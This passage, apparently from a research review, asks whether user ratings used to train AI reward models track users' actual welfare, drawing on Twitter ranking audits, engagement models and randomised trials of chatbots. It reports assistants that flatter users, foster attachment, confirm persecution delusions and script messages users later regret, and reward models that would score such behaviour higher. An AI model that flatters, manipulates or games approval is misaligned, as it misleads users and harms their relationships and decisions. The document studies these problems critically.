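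The psychologist Christopher Hsee found similar mismatches in earlier experiments and did consider them mistakes. He argued that when choosing, people give too much weight to things they can count, such as money, and too little to how they will feel. The survey can't settle this disagreement. A student who takes the higher salary may overrate money, want to support their parents, or misjudge how much the lost sleep would matter. If people choose an option that they correctly predict will make them less happy, they are worse off under a theory of welfare based on feelings, but may not be under a preference theory. The owner who reopens the family shop at a loss could be making such a choice.

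### What Twitter's users said they wanted

The people in that survey did not have to live with any of the choices. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied a system that was already acting on people's behaviour. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. This treats engagement as revealed preference.

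In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet users rated the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Its tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards political opponents. They also made readers think slightly worse of the other political side.

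Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A developer who trained on these answers might therefore please users more while showing them less of what their opponents think.

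The researchers avoided most of this problem with a small change. When several tweets had the same score, they prioritized those without hostility instead of choosing at random. Hostile content then fell sharply, and users didn't see more from their own side. But the researchers had chosen to favor civility, so this feed no longer depended only on users' answers.

The results for the simulated feed are exploratory, and nobody used the feed. It could draw on only about 20 tweets per user, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Wanting to see a tweet is still a preference, and although the researchers recorded how each tweet made people feel at the time, they did not measure whether a different feed would have left people better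 off months later.

### How longer sessions can leave a user worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation for this kind of gap. It starts with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest more of what they enjoy or making it harder for them to stop. Even a host who cares only about the guest's interests could get this wrong.

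In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at items one after another. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item, and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants to continue. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average,

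session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second covers the items that the user looks at afterwards, each of which costs W. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the reflective self wants five items on average:

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit |
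|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

As the content gets more moreish, sessions double in length while the user's benefit falls to zero. If it gets any more moreish, the reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, and the user quits. A company tracking session length would see sessions steadily lengthen until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

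Better content can produce the same session length. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.9, the user looks at ten items because they want all ten, and the benefit is 10. The company can't tell from session length which of the two users it has.

Moreishness is also not always bad. Suppose more moreish items are also somewhat more valuable, so that v is 2 + 0.8p. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Making content more compelling would help users at first and then harm them, although sessions would get longer throughout.

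The same could happen with an assistant that ends every reply by offering to do one more thing. The owner of the business plan might get everything they need from five replies, then drift into five more about logos. If a developer counted continued conversation as a sign of a good reply, the reward model would learn to give higher scores to replies with those offers.

The model shows how engagement can differ from benefit, but not how often it does. The Twitter audit doesn't measure how often either, since users rated single tweets and never said when they would have liked to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Surveys in which people reflect on their choices rely on a similar assumption.

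### Asking for considered values

For AI assistants, some researchers want to replace quick comparisons with longer conversations about what matters. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and discussed what an assistant should consider when responding.

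The chatbot asked participants what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. If someone offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what good the rule protects, or asked them to describe a time they had lived by it or someone they admire. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the person looks for, which they could edit. The list leaves out purely practical criteria. When someone is choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, for example, whether the place allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open does not.

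To decide which values should guide the assistant, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. They then used Google's algorithm for ranking web pages to find the top values in each situation. A value ranks higher if it beats values that have themselves beaten many others, so the top value may not be the most popular.

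Among people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more participants voted, although it fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. This is only one example, and the value came from about 13 of the interviews.

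Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. People who began with ideological statements were just as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. This is some evidence against the worry that the interview leads people to give up their convictions, which arises because *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the method as filtering out ideological slogans. The stories are a bigger concern because they present each change as a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people.

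A developer could train a reward model on the results by having people or another language model rate how well each reply fits the best value for the situation. For the business plan, that value might be helping someone see the risks they would want to know about. But the trial tested only the interviews and the voting. Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later and said they didn't yet know whether users would prefer the resulting assistant. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a $5,550 grant for the next step, fine-tuning an open model.

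Most participants were also saying how an assistant should treat somebody else. Their answers are closer to the norms for a good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose than to a measure of anyone's welfare. The trial didn't address whether advice that followed "Informed Autonomy" would leave the girl better off.

### Rating an answer again after using it

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler change, asking for the same rating twice. Its browser extension, BITE, asks users to rate a conversation with a chatbot soon after it ends. It watches for an email on the same topic, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel. When one arrives, it shows the user the original answer and asks for new ratings. This collects a form of hindsight feedback from real users, which Liang and colleagues had produced by simulation.

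Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average, on scales from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |

Most of the changes were downward, as one would expect if people are too easily impressed at first. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five qualities, the fifth being harmfulness. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 23% chance of at least one significant result. The pilot shows that people will give second ratings, but with eight participants, most of them students or university employees, it can't show how much ratings usually change.

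Gebreegziabher and colleagues also don't show that the second ratings reflect results. A matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the answer, and more than two thirds of the conversations were about homework. The researchers measured no objective outcomes, trained no model on the ratings, and didn't say which of the two ratings is correct.

### Which judgement should count

The job survey used hypothetical choices, which have the biases that Bernheim noted. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that when temptation or family pressure would distort a real decision, a hypothetical answer may be better evidence of what someone wants.

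People may also give answers that make them look good. A Twitter user might be embarrassed to admit enjoying angry posts. The audit suggests that this doesn't fully explain their answers, because people who only wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as on their own side. In the BITE study, the questions may have changed people's standards. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them, and more critical as a result.

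Asking people more questions doesn't necessarily settle which answer should be the standard. Benjamin and colleagues asked some people both which option they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose, and the answers differed 28% of the time. Counting expected happiness, each of these people gave three judgements about the same decision. A researcher could use the most reflective one as the standard, but the choices themselves can't justify this kind of decision, as Bernheim and Rangel argued.

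A later judgement isn't necessarily better either, as the cold-water experiment showed. People can also blame good advice for bad luck. If 60% of businesses survive after reply B and 10% after reply A, as in the earlier example, four in ten owners who received B would still lose their businesses, and some of them would rate the reply poorly. Averaging over many owners would even out the luck, but it wouldn't correct for hindsight bias if nearly all the owners whose businesses failed came to believe that the assistant should have predicted the failure.

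The best reason to prefer a later rating is that the person has since learned something relevant. One BITE participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then found out that the policy had been repealed. Her first judgement rested on a false belief, so it meets Bernheim's definition of a mistake. Other participants also changed their ratings because of new evidence, which they got by trying out an answer or checking it against other sources. Another participant's standards shifted because of the surveys, and it is harder to say what that participant learned.

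A developer who collects second ratings could therefore ask why each rating changed. For example, two owners might lower their ratings of reply A from 5 to 2 after a month, one because of figures showing that the market is too small and the other because of a dinner with a relative who always hated the plan. Only the first owner has given the developer a reason to think the original rating was wrong.

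## Randomised trials comparing what users like with how they fare

Other things happen to a user in the month between two ratings of an answer, so a lower second rating doesn't show how the answer affected them. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how the same person would have fared with a different answer. They can't observe this for any one person, but they can estimate it for a group by randomly assigning people to assistants.

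### What random assignment adds

Suppose business owners who consult a flattering assistant end up poorer than owners who consult a blunt one. The flattery may have cost them money, or owners already in trouble may have chosen the flattering assistant for comfort. If a researcher assigns the assistants at random, both groups will have similar numbers of struggling owners. A later difference too large to be luck must then come from the assistants.

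This reasoning applies only to what the researcher assigned. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk each day, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether having one helped or hurt.

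Random assignment also can't stop people from dropping out of one group more than the other, or from guessing what the researchers hope to find.

### Friendliness that wears off

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people keep liking an assistant that tries to befriend them. The researchers varied the assistant's relationship-seeking, which includes joking, expressing emotion, claiming human experiences and showing interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. Subtracting the vector made the assistant cold and formal.

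Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population, to five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Each person talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The table shows how the two relationship-seeking versions compared with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Advantage of the relationship-seeking versions |
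|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the assistant | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the assistant | +2.7 |
| Comfort sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The gap in engagement ratings narrowed over the month, which the averages don't show. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about the same amount.

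Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. In a behavioural test at the end of the study, 44% of participants took the time to say goodbye to their assistant, but the relationship-seeking versions didn't significantly raise that share on average.

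Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the assistant more over the month while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. That figure alone isn't alarming, because about a quarter would have shown the pattern if liking and wanting had each drifted up or down at random. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern.

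Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties. The relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, and social health by 0.04, with a margin of 0.06. The margins are narrow, so a month of friendlier conversation probably made very little difference to either. It lifted mood right after each chat by 2.5 points out of 100, but that effect also shrank.

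The researchers also assigned the topic of conversation. People who discussed emotional matters initially liked their conversations more than people who discussed politics, by 3.9 points. But after a month, their emotional health was worse than that of the politics group, though by only 0.06 standard deviations, a tiny difference.

### Rewards fitted to first impressions

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the early preferences developers usually train on overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour later.

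This error is hard to detect with pairwise accuracy. People rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging in both the first session and the twentieth, so a reward model fitted to either session would rank them in the same order. But the size of the gap would differ, and that affects the result of RLHF. Suppose a developer treats 10 rating points as 1 point of reward, sets the penalty weight at one quarter, and starts with an assistant that behaves like a friend in 10% of its replies. At the mathematical optimum, training on first-session ratings (a reward gap of 1.1) raises that share to 90%, while training on twentieth-session ratings (a reward gap of 0.4) raises it to 35%. A reward based on emotional health, where the gap was zero, would leave it at 10%.

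Participants found the vector most engaging at half strength and disliked it at full strength, so stronger optimisation wouldn't necessarily produce the friendliest possible assistant. But half strength also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for AI companionship. A reward model that learned exactly what people found engaging would therefore lead a developer to choose the strength that made people most attached, without improving their health.

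### Advice that people follow

A developer might treat people acting on advice as better evidence that it was good than a high rating, because acting takes more effort. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied what people did with advice and how they felt afterwards. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for a single 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies and interests.

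About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. More than 60% followed advice even when an automated grader judged the stakes to be high.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about problems is unpleasant. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 points lower, with plausible values from −0.07 to +0.04. The advice had changed what people did, but it left them no better off than a chat about hobbies such as gardening or football.

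People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 points more than people who ignored it. This difference doesn't prove that the advice works, though a company looking only at its own users might think it does. In the hobby group, people who followed suggestions also improved more, by 0.17 points. Participants chose whether to follow advice, and someone who is ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

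The trial can't show that AI advice is useless, because every group talked to a chatbot and both kinds of conversation may have helped a little. A single conversation is a small intervention, and a well-being score may miss a benefit such as seeing a doctor in time. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen.

### Does personalisation help?

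In half of the advice conditions, the chatbot could see the user's personal details and questionnaire answers. Those users followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher, with plausible values from 0.01 to 0.08. So the advice people followed more often also left them better off. But personalised advice still did no better than the chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation probably offset some of the harm of dwelling on a problem.

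Other trials don't confirm the benefit. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, and found no effect on emotional or social health. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's assistant remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of the user's survey answers, and a third group's had no personal information.

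Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the assistant, how much they regretted sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it. In the first session, people with personalised assistants were about 0.4 standard deviations less receptive to the advice, the opposite of what Luettgau and colleagues found. The gap then narrowed, especially in the survey group.

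Akbulut and colleagues also asked how comfortable people felt seeking advice from other humans. Comfort fell over the five days in the group without personalisation and in the memory group, but the survey group stayed about as comfortable with friends and experts as before. A fall like this could be an early sign of harm. But the trial had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so it can't show that the assistants caused the fall. Answering questions about advice every day might have had the same effect. The researchers didn't measure general well-being. The closest measure was people's confidence in their own abilities, which personalisation didn't change.

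### Agreeable assistants

In the trials of friendliness and advice, people's approval was mostly a poor predictor of whether they would fare better. The results were worse in trials of sycophancy, where people gave higher ratings to an assistant that made them less willing to mend a quarrel.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined being the person an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

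The table shows how much higher or lower answers were with the sycophantic assistant, on scales that ran up to 7:

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

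According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the version published in *Science* in 2026 covers more than 2,400 participants and reaches the same conclusions. People described the two kinds of assistant as objective equally often, so they apparently didn't notice that the sycophantic one was taking their side.

A reward model fitted to the ratings of quality would score the sycophantic assistant higher. Whether that would be an error under the welfare standard depends partly on whether apologising benefits the user. It often does, but some relationships aren't worth repairing, and in the second experiment nobody had judged who was at fault. The researchers asked people what they were willing to do but didn't check whether anyone apologised. Much of the harm may also fall on the other person in the quarrel, and neither the ratings nor a measure of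 the user's welfare would include that harm.

The comparison may also overstate the effect of sycophancy. The other assistant was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, not just to avoid flattery, so some of the difference may come from people becoming more apologetic after criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by including a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives and took no side. In their main trial, 1,364 Americans had a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

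People found the sycophantic assistant more helpful and understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seem less satisfying once a chatbot makes people feel almost as well understood. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the drop in satisfaction, because the researchers didn't randomise how understood people felt.

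The drop in satisfaction is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The drop is also relative to neutral AI, so it doesn't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The sycophantic assistant didn't make people less open to being wrong or change how understood they felt by other people.

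In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three assistants, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6% of them. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Of all the data in the trials, these picks are the most similar to what reward models learn from. If the other two assistants had split the remaining picks equally, a Bradley–Terry fit would score the sycophantic one higher than each of them by ln(54.6/22.7), or about 0.88.

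In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 participants each discuss a relationship problem with an agreeable chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post on the experiment, people enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

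That last result suggests that the sycophantic assistants in these trials behave much like ordinary products. Cheng and colleagues also checked that theirs endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did in 2025. The evidence on learning is weaker because Hall and Hart asked people how much they had learned instead of testing them, and someone who has just defended an opinion at length may feel better informed without having learned anything new.

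### Comparisons with human advisers

An assistant can also receive much higher ratings without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

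People rated the AI adviser about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human one for trustworthiness and for the quality of its advice. These differences are far larger than any that Kirk or Luettgau and their colleagues found in well-being. The AI also affirmed what people were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet people donated an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was significant.

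When the human and AI advisers named an amount, they suggested almost the same one, about £36. When asked directly what it would do, the model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so in conversation it had apparently adapted to the people it was advising. Its advice differed from the human advisers' mainly in having more facts, more reasons and about eight times as many words. A reward model fitted to these ratings would give the AI's style of advice much higher scores, even though both styles led to similar decisions.

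The result doesn't rule out that AI advice lowered donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human, although the ratings favoured the AI just as clearly among those who did. Donations also don't measure the giver's welfare, because a larger gift does more for people at risk of malaria but leaves the giver with less money.

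### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and who would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also reported more social support and saw other people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. Mood, broader well-being and working hours didn't change significantly. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

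These effects are small, and the trial has some weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues planned it to detect an effect of 0.3, and when a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. An analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers. Participants also knew they were giving something up, and may have made a special effort to see friends.

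Still, the written comments suggest how useful answers could make people lonelier. Some participants said that without AI they had asked family, friends or colleagues for things like recipes or ideas at work. An assistant's recipe may be excellent and deserve a high score by any standard that judges one reply at a time. But the user no longer phones someone to ask for it, and the lost contact adds up over hundreds of good replies.

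### A chatbot built to improve well-being

Assistants can also measurably help users, at least according to their makers. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks users how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting a friend. They assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

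By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience grew. Their scores for mindfulness and for flourishing, a broad index that includes meaning and relationships, stayed steady, while those of students on the waiting list fell. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

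Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The waiting list is a weak comparison, because students who know their new app is meant to make them happier may report more happiness whatever it does. The statistical evidence is also weak. The main table reports tests of 11 trends over time, and the eight significant ones have p-values between 0.013 and 0.040. None would remain significant after a standard correction for 11 tests, though most of the results point the same way.

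Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, may be another example. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), no earlier mental health chatbot built on generative AI had shown clinical results in a published trial.

If these benefits are real, they are evidence that chatbots people enjoy can also improve their lives. Students used Flourish on about three and a half days a week, well over the required two, so they presumably liked it. But Cachia and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that users liked more or less, so the trial can't show whether training on users' approval would have preserved the features that helped, such as sending people away from the app to talk to somebody.

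### What the trials measured

The trials used different measures of how people fared, which partly explains why their results differ:

| Measure | Groups differed | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Kirk and colleagues, right after chats; Cachia and colleagues, positive feelings only | Zhao and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues, over three weeks |
| Mental health or general well-being | Luettgau and colleagues, right after the chat | Luettgau and colleagues, weeks later; Kirk and colleagues, for friendliness; Zhao and colleagues |
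| Loneliness | Zhao and colleagues; Cachia and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues, as part of social health |
| Satisfaction with social life | Ibrahim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
| Behaviour or intentions towards others | Cheng and colleagues, intentions | Maier and colleagues, donations |
| Learning | Hall and Hart, self-reported | None |

Narrower social measures changed more often than broad measures of mental health, which hardly changed. Assistants may mainly affect people's relationships, with effects on their general well-being taking longer than a few weeks to appear. The differences could also be due to chance, since researchers who measure many things will find some that way. A longer trial with one main outcome, named in advance, could help to decide between these explanations.

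The measures also fit different theories of welfare. Mood ratings come closest to experienced utility, though a rating just after a chat covers only one moment of the day. Friendship and knowledge appear on most objective lists, but the trials relied on participants' own reports and did not check whether friendships lasted or participants learned anything. None of the trials measured informed preference, which would have meant asking participants what they would have wanted from the assistant if they had known its effects.

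The trials were also too short to settle a case like the business plan. The longest lasted six weeks, and the owner might take a year to lose their savings. If most of the harm from flattery comes through a few large decisions, a trial of everyday conversations would probably miss it.

### From assistants to reward models

None of these trials tested a reward model. The researchers changed assistants' behaviour with written instructions or by adjusting a model's internal activity, or they blocked access to AI. To conclude that reward models make a corresponding error, we have to assume that a reward model would score the better-liked behaviour higher, that training would then shift an assistant about as far towards it as the researchers did, and that users would react the same way.

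A reward model fitted to the public comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied would probably score agreeable replies higher. But people's preference for agreeable replies in those comparisons was modest, so it may push a model towards agreement much less than a developer's instruction to treat everything the user did as justified. Developers also train on other signals, such as rules about honesty, which may counteract that push.

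Most of the trials also had each person rate a single assistant after a whole conversation, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons between replies to the same request. An assistant could get higher overall ratings even if its individual replies would lose most of those comparisons. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment came closer to testing rewards directly, because its participants used chatbots trained on different feedback, though that feedback came from a simulated customer.

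Researchers could run existing reward models on the conversations from these trials, without recruiting anyone new, to help find out whether the models favour sycophancy. If a model gave higher scores to the conversations that left people less willing to repair a quarrel, it would be rewarding the behaviour that had this effect. If it scored both sets equally, the trial would still be evidence against the sycophantic assistant, but not against that reward model.

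## Evidence from deployed assistants

A trial with a few thousand participants will rarely include someone going through a divorce or making a ruinous investment. Companies that run assistants can look for such cases in millions of real conversations. Some also train reward models on their users' reactions and can observe what happens when the resulting assistants are released to the public.

### Three ways to lose control of a decision

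Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They were looking for what they call disempowerment. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it:

1. makes their beliefs about reality less accurate
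2. leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs
3. leads them to actions that don't fit their values

One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the land is only scrub, when endangered species live there. It might describe the land correctly but pressure them into ranking jobs above nature. Or the person might know the facts and what they value, ask the assistant to draft a public comment, and send the draft even though it misstates their position.

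"Values" here means lasting principles, not passing wants, so the definition is closer to an informed-preference theory than to one based on feelings or a list of goods. If reply A left the owner of the weak business plan believing that the market was large, it would disempower them even if they enjoyed reading it. An owner who knew the figures and reopened the family shop to keep a promise would not be disempowered, even if they lost money. An assistant that replaced someone's values with better ones would still disempower them.

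Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential over a patient, who depends on the doctor for both treatment and an understanding of the illness. Most doctors don't abuse it. The researchers graded the potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or the user might hand over all moral judgement to it. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

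### What the conversations contained

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its grades were within one level. This is a lenient test, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people hadn't rated severe.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software, which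 made up about 40% of all use.

The assistant agreed too readily with users' suspicions more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. Users usually asked it to agree. In some conversations, it responded to ordinary technical glitches with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and users extended their stories of persecution with each confirmation. In others, it told people that their partners were narcissists, or wrote complete romantic messages for them and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

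Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, or about 270, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the assistant had drafted. The researchers found no harm to value judgements in this sample. Harm was more common when users treated the assistant as an authority or had become attached to it.

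These figures could be too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the conversation to complain. But Sharma and colleagues had only the transcripts, so their grader couldn't check whether someone who reported a stalker really had one. It may have counted some true beliefs as false, which would make the figures too high.

### Approval and regret

Users of Claude can give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers applied the same grading to more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 and compared the share of thumbs up with the average:

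| Type of interaction | Approval compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher for all three |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had made a value judgement that wasn't authentically theirs | Much lower |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

People who had sent messages drafted by the assistant wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

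The most natural explanation is that people notice harm when something outside the conversation contradicts the advice. Someone who sends a message the assistant scripted and gets blocked by the recipient learns within hours that the advice was bad. But a false belief feels true until some fact contradicts it, and a person who believes in a conspiracy can treat almost any fact as further proof.

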